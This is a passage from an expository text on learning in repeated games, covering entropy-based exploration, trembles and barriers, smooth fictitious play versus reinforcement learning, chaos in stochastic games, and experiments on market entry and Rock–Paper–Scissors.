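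The outcome is worse with constant steps. Players who use the basic rule without trembles are certain to lock in on some profile, and none of the four profiles in Matching Pennies is an equilibrium. Removing the randomness doesn't help. If players update their log-ratios once a round using exact expected payoffs, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1 + ε²/4 each round while it is small, because each step follows a straight line where the solution curves inwards.

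Roth–Erev learners do converge in this game, by Beggs's result for constant-sum games. Under the adjusted replicator equation, the speed at which a player's log-ratio changes depends on that player's own strategy, so the volume argument fails. In Matching Pennies, areas shrink everywhere except at the equilibrium.

### Rewarding randomness

A more general way to make volumes shrink is to reward players for staying random. Suppose each player tries to maximise its expected payoff plus η times the entropy of its strategy,

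H = −(x₁ ln x₁ + x₂ ln x₂ + …).

The entropy is 0 for a pure strategy and highest when all actions are equally likely, and η is the entropy weight. The mean dynamics gain a second term:

dx_j/dt = x_j(u_j − ū) + η · x_j(−ln x_j − H).

The new term raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. When we subtract the growth rate of one action from that of another, ū and H cancel. If z is the log-ratio of the two actions and D their payoff difference, what remains is

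dz/dt = D − ηz.

The existing preference now decays at rate η while the current payoff difference adds to it. Geng, Chen and colleagues, in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, interpret this decay as forgetting. The resulting preference is a sum of all past payoff differences, with a difference from s units of time ago weighted by e^(−ηs). With η = 0.1, a payoff difference keeps about 37 per cent of its original weight after 10 units of time and less than 1 per cent after 50.

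The no-regret learners in the instability theorem also have an entropy penalty, but they weigh it against total payoffs that keep growing, so the penalty matters less over time. Here the learners discount old payoffs, so the penalty keeps its weight.

At a rest point D = ηz, so the ratio of two probabilities is e^(D/η). In other words, each action's probability is proportional to

e^(u_j/η).

This is the softmax formula. With η = 0.2, an action that pays 1 more than another is about 148 times as likely. Economists call a rest point of this kind a quantal response equilibrium, and one always exists. No action's probability can stay below a certain minimum, because a preference can't stay larger than the largest payoff difference divided by η. In the example game with η = 0.1, each player plays A at least once in about 22,000 rounds on average, however badly A has done.

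To see whether the rest point is stable, we displace the log-ratios slightly. The matrix J gives the effect of each log-ratio on each payoff difference, while the entropy term shrinks every displacement at rate η. The rest point is stable exactly when η exceeds the largest real part of J's eigenvalues, which is the fastest rate at which displacements would grow under the payoffs alone.

In Matching Pennies, the eigenvalues of J are i/2 and −i/2. Their real parts are zero, so any positive η is enough to stabilise the equilibrium. The players still circle it, but their distance from it shrinks like e^(−ηt), or by about 70 per cent per loop when η = 0.1. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) shows that with two players and two actions each, any non-zero exploration guarantees convergence to a rest point. In the version of Shapley's game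 above, however, the largest real part at the equilibrium is 1/6, so an η below 1/6 slows the outward spiral without stopping it.

### Artificial barriers

Engineers who work with learning automata use a different method to reach mixed equilibria. *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* (Hassan, Oommen and Yazidi, 2022) modifies linear reward-inaction so that a success moves the action's probability towards a barrier p_max slightly below 1, instead of 1, and the other action's probability towards p_min = 1 − p_max. A player that starts between the barriers stays between them, so it can never get stuck playing one action with certainty. A second version, for games whose payoffs can take any value between 0 and 1, multiplies the step by the payoff.

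The barriers add a small stabilising term to the motion near a mixed equilibrium. Hassan and colleagues show that when the mixed equilibrium is the only one, the matrix of the linearised dynamics has a negative trace and a positive determinant, so nearby solutions spiral inwards. In games that also have two strict equilibria, the mixed equilibrium remains unstable and the strict ones are stable.

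The main test is a game of successes and failures in which player 1 should choose its first action with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3. After five million rounds with p_min = 0.01, the average strategies were off by about 0.02. With p_min = 0.002, the error fell to between 0.003 and 0.005, depending on the step size. An accurate average is weak evidence of convergence, because players who circled forever could have one too. In a single run of 30 million rounds with a step size of 0.00001, however, the oscillations shrank over time. The linearised equations predict about four loops in that time, each roughly halving the distance to the equilibrium.

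The barriers shift the rest point more when the equilibrium is pure. In another test, player 1 always chooses its first action at equilibrium and player 2 never chooses its own first action. With p_min = 0.01, the probabilities of these actions at the rest point were 91.7 and 4.0 per cent. Player 1's better action succeeded only slightly more often than its other action, so even a weak pull away from the equilibrium had a large effect. With p_min = 0.001, the probabilities were 99.1 and 0.4 per cent.

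This rule is the basic rule with constant trembles, in different notation. A player with two actions who trembles at rate λ plays an action with probability s = (1 − λ)x + λ/2. When a payoff moves x some fraction of the way to 1, s moves the same fraction of the way to 1 − λ/2, and when x moves towards 0, s moves towards λ/2. These limits are the two barriers, with p_min = λ/2, so constant trembles also stabilise mixed equilibria.

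### Entropy and trembles compared

Near the mixed equilibrium of Matching Pennies, trembles shrink the distance to equilibrium at a rate of λ times the average payoff, which is 1.5λ in this version. Adding a positive constant to every payoff raises this rate, whereas the entropy term's rate stays at η. With either method, an actual learner keeps fluctuating if its step size is constant. Under trembles, the fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points when ε is about an eightieth of λ. If ε is as large as λ, the random steps overwhelm the pull towards the equilibrium.

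In Matching Pennies, neither the barriers nor the entropy term moves the rest point, because both pull towards 50/50, which is already the equilibrium. In the asymmetric game that Hassan and colleagues tested, barriers at 0.01 move the rest point from probabilities of 66.7 and 33.3 per cent to about 65.4 and 31.0 per cent. An entropy weight of 0.0083, which damps the oscillations equally fast, moves it to about 65.4 and 31.4 per cent.

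At a strict equilibrium, entropy-based exploration makes mistakes exponentially rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff, while trembles are equally likely whatever the loss. With trembles, a player uses the wrong action in a share of rounds proportional to λ. Under entropy, this share in the example game is about e^(−2/η) near (A,A) and e^(−1/η) near (B,B), because a deviation lowers the player's payoff by 2 at the first equilibrium and by 1 at the second. With η = 0.2, these shares are 0.005 and 0.7 per cent.

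Trembles and the entropy term also differ in how they move players out of a bad corner. A trembling player whose strategy puts all its probability on B still tries A now and then, and reinforces it. The entropy term is zero at exact certainty, so it never moves a player who puts no probability on A. But if A has even a tiny probability x, the entropy term makes x grow at a proportional rate of about −η ln x, which is larger the smaller x is. Suppose the player's log-ratio is −100 and A now earns 1 more than B. The player needs 100 units of time to return to 50/50 without exploration, and 24 with η = 0.1.

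### How rest points merge and vanish

Entropy can also remove an inferior equilibrium, as large trembles do. In the example game, the rest points are the solutions of η · ln(s/(1 − s)) = 3s − 1, where s is each player's probability of choosing A.

| η | Plays A, near (B,B) | Plays A, interior rest point | Plays A, near (A,A) | Average payoff near (B,B) | Average payoff near (A,A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
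| 0.1 | 0.005% | 30.6% | over 99.99% | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 26.5% | over 99.99% | 2.99 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 6.2% | 18.5% | 99.9% | 2.89 | 3.99 |
| 0.33 | none | none | 99.8% | none | 3.99 |

As η rises, the stable point near (B,B) and the unstable interior point approach each other. They meet and disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation at η ≈ 0.321, where each player chooses A about 12 per cent of the time. Above that value, players near (B,B) move to (A,A).

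Escaping this way lowers the players' payoffs far less than escaping through trembles. Just above the threshold, they earn 3.99 on average, compared with about 3.71 when they escape through trembles. Adding 100 to every payoff leaves the threshold unchanged, but doubling every payoff doubles it.

In other games exploration can remove the better equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study the same dynamics under the name smooth Q-learning. In one example, a stag hunt, two players earn 3 each if both hunt the stag and 1.5 each if neither does. If only one hunts the stag, that player earns 0 and the other earns 2. Hunting the stag is better only if the other player does so with a probability above 0.6. If both players use the same η, the rest point near the better equilibrium disappears when η reaches about 0.36, and play falls to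 the equilibrium where each earns 1.5. When exploration later returns to zero, the players stay there, earning half of what they could earn at the better equilibrium.

The surviving equilibrium in such games is the risk-dominant one, whether or not it has the higher payoff. Exploration by one player can be enough to select it, because a player with a very large η plays close to 50/50, and the other player's best reply to that is the risk-dominant action. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that exploration can improve or worsen outcomes by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game.

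When the players disagree about which equilibrium is better, the result depends on who explores, how much and when. In their Battle of the Sexes, the players earn 1.5 and 1 if both choose the first action, 1 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. If only player 1 explores heavily, player 2 responds to the near-random play by choosing the second action, which it prefers, and player 1 has to follow once it stops exploring. Player 1 gets its preferred equilibrium if only player 2 explores heavily.

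Larger games can behave more simply. In a simulation with ten actions per player and a random potential function, pairs of players that started near different pure profiles first settled on different local optima. Exploration then rose until all the players chose almost uniformly among their actions. As it fell again, every pair converged to the same profile, which happened to be the best one.

Exploration can also create rest points. Kianercy and Galstyan found that some games with a single Nash equilibrium have additional rest points over a range of exploration rates. These additional points do not correspond to any equilibrium, and they vanish when both players' exploration rates go to zero.

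### Chaos in a game with two states

So far the players have faced the same stage game in every round. A stochastic game has several states, each with its own payoffs, and the players' actions affect which state comes next. A player keeps a separate strategy for each state and must consider future payoffs as well as current ones. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a payoff one round later relative to a payoff now.

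Geng and colleagues use actor–critic learners, which have two parts. The critic estimates the value of each action in each state, including discounted future payoffs, and after each round it corrects the estimate for the action just taken. The actor shifts the strategy towards actions with high estimates and adds the entropy term. The critic learns much faster than the actor, so its estimates are nearly correct before the strategies have moved much. The average motion is again dz/dt = D − ηz, but D is now a difference in value rather than in immediate payoff.

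Geng and colleagues prove that a weighted volume is constant when η = 0. Unweighted volume is no longer exactly constant, because a player's strategy affects future states and, through them, the values of its own actions. The weight is the determinant of I − γT, where T is the matrix of transition probabilities between states. With K states, the weight lies between (1 − γ)^K and (1 + γ)^K, so a region still can't shrink to a point, and no fully mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

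Their first example is Matching Pennies with two states. In state A player 1 wins by matching, and in state B by mismatching. The state changes whenever player 1 chooses heads. Without exploration, the outcome depends on how much the players care about the future:

- At γ = 0 the two states don't affect each other, and the strategies follow closed loops in each.
- At γ = 0.5 the loops become entangled, but simulated learners stay close to the theoretical path.
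- At γ = 0.95 the motion is chaotic. Simulated learners follow the theoretical path for a while and then depart from it. Starting points that differ by only 0.001 in each probability lead to quite different paths.

The researchers measured this sensitivity with the largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which neighbouring paths separate. Without exploration, the exponent was close to zero over much of the range of γ and positive when γ was high. With η = 0.1, it was negative throughout the range. At γ = 0.95, ten paths from random starting points all spiralled in to the equilibrium, where each player chooses heads half the time in both states.

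### Cooperation when defection damages the environment

The second example is a prisoner's dilemma in which defection degrades the environment. In the prosperous state, cooperating costs a player c = 1 and gives the other b = 5. Two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 0, and a lone defector earns 5 while the cooperator loses 1. Any defection moves the game to a degraded state in which nobody earns anything. The game returns to the prosperous state with probability q = 0.05 per round, so it stays degraded for 20 rounds on average. The discount factor is 0.9.

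Defecting always pays 1 more in the current round. Cooperating helps to preserve the prosperous state, but only if the other player cooperates too. If both players cooperate with probability x, the advantage of cooperating works out as

D = −1 + 2.483x²/(0.721 − 0.621x²).

D is −1 when nobody cooperates, reaches zero at x ≈ 0.48, and rises to almost 24 when both players always cooperate, so cooperation and defection each sustain themselves. Geng and colleagues compared four levels of exploration. The probabilities and payoffs in the table are the solutions of ηz = D for two players who behave alike.

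| η | Where play can settle (probability of cooperating) | Dividing point for players who start alike | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or almost 100% | 47% | 0.03 or 4.0 |
| 1.5 | almost 100% | none | 4.0 |
| 3 | 52% or almost 100% | 82% | 0.13 or 3.9 |
| 5.5 | 51% | none | 0.13 |

The players reach cooperation from only about half of all starting strategies at η = 0.5, but from every interior starting point at η = 1.5.

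The defecting outcome disappears because the advantage of defecting shrinks as players cooperate more often. At that outcome, a player loses almost 1 by cooperating, which supports a strong preference for defection only if η is small. As η rises, both players cooperate more often, so the prosperous state lasts longer and becomes more valuable to preserve. At η ≈ 0.89, the defecting rest point merges with the dividing point and both vanish. Each increase in cooperation then strengthens the incentive to cooperate, until cooperation is almost certain. D is nearly 24 at that point, so an entropy weight of 1.5 has little effect on behavior there.

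Too much exploration weakens the preference for cooperation in the same way. Above η ≈ 1.96 a new stable point appears where the players act almost at random. Each cooperates about half the time, so both cooperate in only about a quarter of prosperous rounds and the environment is degraded about 94 per cent of the time. Cooperation is then worth only slightly more than defection, which is too little to sustain a strong preference for it when the entropy weight is this large. Players who already cooperate reliably can continue to do so up to η ≈ 4.66, but above that they also drift back to near-random play.

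Players who have learned to cooperate at an intermediate η keep cooperating if η then falls to zero, since the cooperative outcome is stable at every lower value. A designer who knows the payoffs could therefore have them explore at a moderate level first and stop later. Raising η to 5.5 and lowering it slowly also works here, because the near-random rest point disappears on the way down, but the players earn almost nothing until it does.

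## Reinforcement compared with best response

The entropy weight η also appears in best-response rules, which do not reinforce played actions. A player who best-responds normally needs more information than one who learns by reinforcement, but can discover that an action has a higher payoff without trying it.

### Fictitious play, exact and smooth

A player who uses fictitious play chooses a best response to the frequencies of its opponent's past actions, as though those actions came from a fixed distribution. Suppose player 2 has chosen A in a share b of the n rounds so far. In the example game, player 1 plays A if b is above 1/3. After the next round, b moves 1/(n + 1) of the way to 1 if player 2 chose A, or to 0 if player 2 chose B. As Benaïm and Hirsch (1999) recount in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, the procedure began in 1951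 as a method for solving games and later became a theory of how players learn.

The exact rule changes abruptly at b = 1/3. It also picks a single action in every round except at a tie, so the players' behaviour can't converge to a mixed equilibrium, even if their average play does. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, avoided this problem with an idea from Harsanyi. In their model, payoffs include small random shocks each round, and each player sees only its own shocks. The players still play exact best replies, but their choices look random to anyone who can't see the shocks.

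With one particular distribution of shocks, the probability that player 1 chooses A is

1/(1 + e^(−(3b − 1)/η)),

where 3b − 1 is A's estimated advantage. This is the softmax formula that followed from the reward for randomness, now applied to payoffs that the player estimates from its record. With η = 0.2, player 1 chooses A 99.995 per cent of the time if player 2 has always played A, and 0.7 per cent of the time if player 2 has always played B.

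### Both players at (B,A)

Suppose the players have spent 100 rounds at (B,A), each earning 2 per round. If player 1 uses fictitious play, it calculates that A would earn 4 and switches to A in the next round. A Roth–Erev player who started with propensities of 5 and 5 now has 5 for A and 205 for B, so it tries A with a probability of 2.4 per cent. Once it tries A and earns 4, that probability rises to 4.2 per cent. A basic reinforcer with ε = 0.1 has almost certainly locked in to B.

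Player 2 also has a reason to switch, because it has seen player 1 play only B and so expects 3 from B and 2 from A. If both players play exact best responses, they switch in the same round and reach (A,B), where they again earn 2.

What happens next depends on how much of the past the players remember. Players who reply only to the last round alternate between (B,A) and (A,B) forever. Players who count all past rounds, as in fictitious play, stay at (A,B) for about 50 rounds. By then player 1 has played A in a third of all rounds, so player 2 returns to A. Player 2 has played A in two thirds of them, so player 1 keeps playing A, and they stay at (A,A) from then on. Fictitious players thus reach the point where A is the better action for both by round 150, while the trembling reinforcers described earlier, starting from (B,A) in round 100, did not reach it until about round 2,200.

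Even with a long memory, players who best respond to past play may never coordinate. Suppose that each player earns 3 when their actions match and 2 when they don't, so that A is the better action if the other player chooses it more than half the time. Player 1 starts as though it had seen A half a round more often than B, and player 2 starts with the reverse. Player 1 therefore plays A and player 2 plays B. Each player's record now leans the other way by half a round, so both switch actions, and they do so again every round. Both frequencies converge to 1/2, the mixed equilibrium, but the players mismatch every time and earn 2, whereas players who randomized independently would average 2.5.

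(In the original game such swapping cannot last. Each mismatch contains exactly one A, so the two frequencies of A add up to about 1, whereas players who switch together must both be near 1/3 when they do so.)

Inertia solves the problem. If each player repeats its last action with probability 1/2 and otherwise plays its best response, then from (B,A) there is a 1 in 4 chance that only player 1 switches, which leads to (A,A), and a 1 in 4 chance that only player 2 switches, which leads to (B,B). The players therefore reach an equilibrium after two rounds on average, and the two equilibria are equally likely.

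When players look only at the last round and smooth their choices with η = 0.2, the player who should switch from A to B fails to do so 0.7 per cent of the time. The swapping therefore lasts about 150 rounds on average, and it nearly always ends at (A,A). In the game with equal prizes, players who swap have estimates that leave them almost indifferent between the actions. With smoothing, they choose each action about half the time and soon match by chance.

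Benaïm and Hirsch prove that in games with two players and two actions each, if the smoothed game has only finitely or countably many equilibria, each player's action frequencies converge to one of those equilibria with probability one. If the players' shocks are independent, the frequencies of whole action profiles also converge to what independent players would produce at that equilibrium, so synchronised mismatching can't persist.

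### Two rules with nearly the same average motion

Reinforcement and smooth fictitious play use different information, but on average they move strategies similarly. *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) showed that both follow a perturbed form of the replicator equation, provided the reinforcement learners experiment. With two actions, A and B, the calculation for smooth fictitious play takes three steps. Let x be the probability of A, z = ln(x/(1 − x)) its log-ratio, and D the current expected payoff difference between A and B.

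1. The player's estimate of that difference is an average over n rounds, so the next round moves it, on average, a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the way to D.
2. Under softmax, z equals the estimate divided by η, so z changes by (D − ηz)/(η(n + 1)) on average.
3. A small change in z changes x by x(1 − x) times as much.

The expected change in x is therefore approximately

[1/(η(n + 1))] · x(1 − x)(D − ηz).

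This is the entropy-based motion of the previous section, apart from the factor in front. So a player who gives smoothed best replies to the whole record moves, on average, like a reinforcement learner with an added reward for randomness.

Now take a Roth–Erev player who credits a share e of each payoff to the action it did not play, as a form of experimentation. If A and B earn u_A and u_B on average and Q is the sum of the propensities, the expected change in x is approximately

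(1/Q) · [x(1 − x)D + e((1 − x)u_B − x·u_A)].

Both formulas contain the replicator term x(1 − x)D and add a term that keeps x away from 0 and 1. The added terms differ in form, but both become small when η and e are small. The formulas then differ mainly in that one has 1/(η(n + 1)) where the other has 1/Q.

### Speed

Q grows by the player's payoff each round, so it is roughly the average payoff times n. Smooth fictitious play is therefore faster by a factor of about the average payoff divided by η. In the example game, the average payoff is 3 and η = 0.2, so smooth fictitious play is about 15 times faster. Both rules slow down as the rounds accumulate, so a change that starts at round 100 and takes a reinforcer until round 1,000 takes a smooth fictitious player until about round 117.

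Adding 100 to every payoff slows the Roth–Erev player by a further factor of about 34 but doesn't affect the fictitious player, whose formula contains only payoff differences. Multiplying every payoff by the same number greater than 1 speeds up the fictitious player but leaves the Roth–Erev player's replicator term unchanged, because D and Q grow together.

### Stability of mixed equilibria

Whether players can stay near a mixed equilibrium depends on how small deviations from it grow. Suppose a deviation grows at rate μ under the replicator equation. *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004) shows that the matrix that determines this rate also governs smooth fictitious play, apart from a factor of 1/η and an extra term of −1. For small η, the deviation therefore grows at a rate of about μ/η − 1 under smooth fictitious play, with time measured as the logarithm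 of the number of rounds.

At the mixed equilibrium of the example game, μ is 2/3 in one direction. With η = 0.1, a deviation in that direction grows like n^5.4 under smooth fictitious play, but only like n^(1/4) under the Roth–Erev rule. Both rules lead away from the mixture, but doubling the deviation takes about 14 per cent more rounds under smooth fictitious play and 16 times as many under the Roth–Erev rule.

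In Matching Pennies, the extra −1 makes the average motion of smooth fictitious play spiral inwards, as the entropy term does.

Hofbauer and Hopkins use this matrix to ask when a mixed equilibrium is stable for every admissible way of smoothing the best reply, not only softmax. In a two-player game, the values of μ at a fully mixed equilibrium add up to zero. For the equilibrium to stay stable as the noise vanishes, none can have a positive real part, so all the real parts must be zero. They prove that this condition can hold for every form of smoothing only if the game is zero-sum, or becomes zero-sum after a rescaling that leaves best replies unchanged. In such games, smooth play converges to the equilibrium from every starting point. In games that can be rescaled to give both players the same payoffs, fully mixed equilibria are always unstable when the noise is small.

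When two players have two actions each, almost every game belongs to one of these two classes. The class depends on the sum of each player's payoffs at (A,A) and (B,B) minus the sum of its payoffs at the two mismatches. The game is one of common interest if this difference has the same sign for both players, and one of conflict if the signs are opposite. The difference is 3 for both players in the example game, and 2 and −2 in Matching Pennies. Larger games can belong to neither class, and their mixed equilibria may be stable under one form of smoothing and unstable under another.

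The published result shows that if a mixed equilibrium is locally stable under smooth fictitious play, it is also locally stable under reinforcement with experimentation. It does not establish the converse, so reinforcers might settle at a mixture that smooth fictitious players would leave. The working-paper version, Hopkins (2000), had made the stronger claim that the two rules have identical stability properties at mixed equilibria.

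### Where the equivalence stops

The comparison no longer holds near the corners, where each player almost always chooses the same action. A smooth fictitious player keeps trying every action at some minimum rate, but a reinforcer who does not experiment can get stuck at a corner even where the average motion leads away from it.

When learning steps are large, best-responders who reply only to the last round overreact by switching at the same time, which moves them from one mismatch to another. Reinforcement learners may instead settle on one action after a few payoffs and stop reacting.

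Long-run results also understate how much speed matters in practice. In *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, Duffy and Hopkins (2004) treat 1/η = 5 as a typical value, in a laboratory game with payoffs of about 8 dollars a round. At these values, the average motion of smooth fictitious play is about 40 times as fast as that of a Roth–Erev learner, so the two rules could behave quite differently over 100 rounds even if they have the same limit.

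### Reinforcing what an action would have earned

Several learning rules fall between reinforcement and best response, and they help separate the effect of information from the effect of the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games* (Funai, 2019) keeps the Roth–Erev rule but lets players observe forgone payoffs, which are what the actions they didn't play would have earned. After each round, a player adds the payoff it received to the propensity of the action it played, and adds each other action's forgone payoff, possibly discounted, to that action's propensity.

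This player knows as much as a fictitious player needs to know, yet it does worse than an ordinary reinforcer. If it counts forgone payoffs in full, each action's propensity grows by that action's payoff whether or not the player chose it. The player ends up choosing actions in proportion to their expected payoffs. In the example game, that means solving

p = (2 + 2p)/(5 + p),

where p is each player's probability of A. The solution is about 0.56. The players mismatch in almost half of all rounds and earn about 2.82, less than at either pure equilibrium. Funai's theorem guarantees convergence to this mixture, and his condition also gives convergence to a single mixture if the players discount forgone payoffs, as long as they give them more than about 63 per cent of full weight.

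Ordinary Roth–Erev learners reach (A,A) or (B,B) with certainty in the same game because playing an action more often also reinforces it more often, so a small lead grows. Counting forgone payoffs in full removes this feedback, and the proportional choice rule does not replace it. Even if player 2 always played A, player 1 would choose A only two thirds of the time, since A yields 4 and B yields 2. A softmax of average payoffs responds much more strongly to the same difference. The harm therefore comes from combining this update rule with this choice rule, and information about forgone payoffs would help a player who used it differently.

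### Estimating values from one's own payoffs

Individual Q-learning changes the information instead. Leslie and Collins, in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, study players who see only their own payoffs. Each keeps an estimated value for every action and chooses by softmax. After playing an action, it moves that action's estimate towards the payoff by a step of ε divided by the probability with which it chose the action. Rare actions get few updates, but each update is correspondingly larger, so every estimate moves on average at the same rate:

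ε · (expected payoff − estimate).

A fictitious player's estimates move this way on average when ε = 1/(n + 1). In a two-player game, the estimates therefore move the same way on average under both rules, even though one rule does not use observations of the opponent's actions.

Suppose player 1 at (B,A) estimates A's payoff at 2 and B's at 3, perhaps because player 2 used to play B. Player 1 now earns 2 from B, so its estimate for B falls. With η = 0.2, by the time that estimate reaches 2.5, the probability that player 1 chooses A has risen from 0.7 per cent to 7.6 per cent, even if it has not yet tried A. A Roth–Erev player in the same position would have become more likely to choose B after every payoff of 2.

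The missing information makes learning noisier. When A has a probability of 0.007, a single trial of it moves the estimate about 150 times as far as ε alone would. If ε is above 0.007, the estimate overshoots the payoff from that trial.

Leslie and Collins point out that players who rely on values generally cannot play a Nash equilibrium exactly. At the mixed equilibrium of the example game, both actions are worth 8/3, so a player cannot derive the required probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 from the values. Softmax assigns equal probabilities to actions with equal values, so it plays each action half the time. Such players can still reach a Nash distribution, also called a quantal response equilibrium.

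The following table compares the four rules in the example game, assuming full weight on forgone payoffs and an η well below 0.32, the value at which the rest point near (B,B) disappears.

| Rule | What the player observes | How it chooses | Long-run play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth–Erev | own payoffs | in proportion to total payoffs | (A,A) or (B,B) |
| Roth–Erev with forgone payoffs | own and forgone payoffs | in proportion to total payoffs | A 56% of the time |
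| Smooth fictitious play | the other player's actions, and its own payoff table | softmax of average payoffs | near (A,A) or (B,B) |
| Individual Q-learning | own payoffs | softmax of estimated values | near (A,A) or (B,B) |

### Shapley's cycle

Best response doesn't guarantee an equilibrium either. In Shapley's game, where player 1 wins by matching and player 2 by staying one action ahead, fictitious play keeps cycling. Suppose both have been playing action 1. Player 2 switches to action 2 and starts to win. Player 1 continues with action 1 until player 2 has played action 2 more often than any other action, then switches to action 2. Player 2 takes time to notice this switch before moving to action 3.

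Each switch takes longer than the last because the new action has to outweigh a longer history of play. On the limiting cycle, each stage lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so a full cycle of six stages multiplies the total number of rounds by about ten. The stage that has just ended always makes up almost a third of all rounds played, so the frequencies never converge.

Together, the players earn 1 per round this way, because exactly one of them wins each time. At the only equilibrium they average 2/3, because often neither wins.

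Small amounts of noise do not stop the cycle. In *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, Leslie and Collins construct another payoff-based rule with the same long-run behaviour as smooth fictitious play. Both rules converge in two-player zero-sum games and in games with a common payoff for any number of players, but both can fail to converge in Shapley's game. Benaïm and Hirsch prove that smooth fictitious play has zero probability of converging in Jordan's game, in which three players each try to mismatch another, over a broad range of settings with little noise. Escaping such cycles requires a different kind of learner, such as one that tests its beliefs and replaces them when they fail.

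### Wrong beliefs that nothing corrects

A best-responder can also stop at a profile for a reason similar to a reinforcer's. Suppose player 1 can first stay out, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or enter. If it enters, player 2 can share, which gives each player 3, or fight, which gives each player 0. Player 2 would share. But if player 1 believes the chance of a fight is greater than 1 in 3, it stays out, and as long as it stays out, it sees nothing that could change that belief.

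Fudenberg and Levine named such outcomes self-confirming equilibria. Each player gives a best reply to its beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything it observes, but they may be wrong about what would follow an action it never takes. In a one-round game with simultaneous moves, a player using fictitious play avoids this error if it sees its opponent's actions and knows its own payoffs, because it can calculate the result of any switch. If it does not know its payoffs, it can still make the error. For example, Player 1 could stay at (B,A) forever if it believed that matching on A gave a payoff of only 1.

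Experimentation removes the problem here too. Suppose player 1 starts as though it had seen player 2 fight once and share once. An exact fictitious player expects 1.5 from entering, so it never enters. A smooth fictitious player with η = 0.2 initially enters 7.6 per cent of the time, so it first enters after about 13 rounds on average. After seeing player 2 share twice, it enters more than half the time.

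### People deciding whether to enter a market

Duffy and Hopkins tested both kinds of learning on a game with six players. In each round, every player either stayed out of a market and received $8.00, or entered and received an amount that depended on how many players entered.

| Number of entrants | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each | $10.20 | $8.20 | $6.20 | $4.20 | $2.20 | $0.20 |

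The game has 15 pure equilibria, in each of which two players enter and four stay out. It also has an equilibrium in which everyone enters with probability 0.22, and others in which only some players randomise. Duffy and Hopkins proved that Roth–Erev learners converge to a pure equilibrium with probability one, and that smooth fictitious players come close to a pure equilibrium if η is small. Both theories therefore predict that players will split into those who always enter and those who always stay out, which earlier experiments had not found.

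The experiment had nine sessions, each with six new subjects and 100 rounds. In three sessions, subjects saw only their own payoffs and didn't know they were playing a game with others. In three more, they knew the payoff table and saw how many people had entered. In the last three, they also saw who had entered.

A Gini coefficient measured sorting. It is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.667 if two people make all the entries. Over the last ten rounds it averaged 0.62 for subjects who saw only their own payoffs, 0.50 for those who saw the number of entrants, and 0.65 for those who saw who entered. Only the last group sustained a pure equilibrium. Two of its three sessions reached one, in rounds 54 and 85, and kept it to the end. The third session held one for only seven rounds.

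These results support the prediction about where play ends up, but not the one about speed. If subjects had switched from reinforcement to fictitious play once they had the necessary information, the second group should have sorted much faster than the first, but it sorted slightly less. Seeing who had entered did help, although neither theory uses that information, since payoffs depend only on how many enter. Hopkins (2008) acknowledges in *Modelling How People Learn in Games* that current learning models leave out this use of information.

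A possible explanation, based on one session, is that persistent entry can discourage rivals when players can see who enters. Three subjects kept entering, although this cut their average payoff to $6.20 for ten rounds, until one gave up and left the market to the other two. Duffy and Hopkins looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found no other clear case.

Subjects used forgone payoffs when they could. In the two groups with more information, the decision to enter depended on what subjects would have earned by entering in the rounds when they stayed out, and hardly at all on what they had earned when they entered. Among subjects who saw only their own payoffs, the decision depended mainly on what they had earned by entering. The evidence on sorting is more limited, because there were three sessions per group and the incentive was weak. At equilibrium, an entrant earns only 20 cents more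 than a subject who stays out.

### People in games with unstable mixed equilibria

In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) asked whether people leave a mixed equilibrium that is unstable under best-response learning. They added a fourth action, Dumb, to two versions of Rock–Paper–Scissors. The table lists a player's payoffs in experimental francs.

| Outcome for the player | Unstable game | Stable game |
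|---|---|---|
| Wins with Rock, Paper or Scissors | 120 | 150 |
| Ties with one of these | 90 | 60 |
| Loses with one of these | 0 | 0 |
| Plays one of these against Dumb | 20 | 20 |
| Plays Dumb against one of these | 90 | 90 |
| Plays Dumb against Dumb | 0 | 0 |

Both games have the same single equilibrium, in which a player chooses Dumb half the time and each of the other actions a sixth of the time. In the stable game, fictitious play converges to this equilibrium. In the unstable game, it approaches a cycle through Rock, Paper and Scissors, and players stop choosing Dumb. During the cycle, one action is always so frequent in the opponent's past play that the action which beats it has an expected payoff of at least 90, which is the payoff from Dumb.

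The TASP in the title is the time average of this cycle. In Shapley's original process, average play doesn't converge because the stages of the cycle keep getting longer. If players gradually forget old rounds, the cycle runs at a steady pace and average play converges, in this case to a third on each of Rock, Paper and Scissors.

In each of twelve sessions, twelve subjects played 80 rounds with a new random partner each round (a tornado warning cut one session to 70). They knew the payoffs and saw how many subjects chose each action. Half the sessions paid $5 for 100 francs and the other half paid $2. Higher pay should act like a smaller η, so learning theory predicts that subjects will play Dumb less often in the unstable game and more often in the stable one. Quantal response equilibrium, which does not take stability into account, predicts that they will play Dumb more often in both games.

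| Game and pay | Share of choices that were Dumb |
|---|---|
| Unstable, high | 26.3% |
| Unstable, low | 36.8% |
| Stable, high | 37.8% |
| Stable, low | 42.0% |

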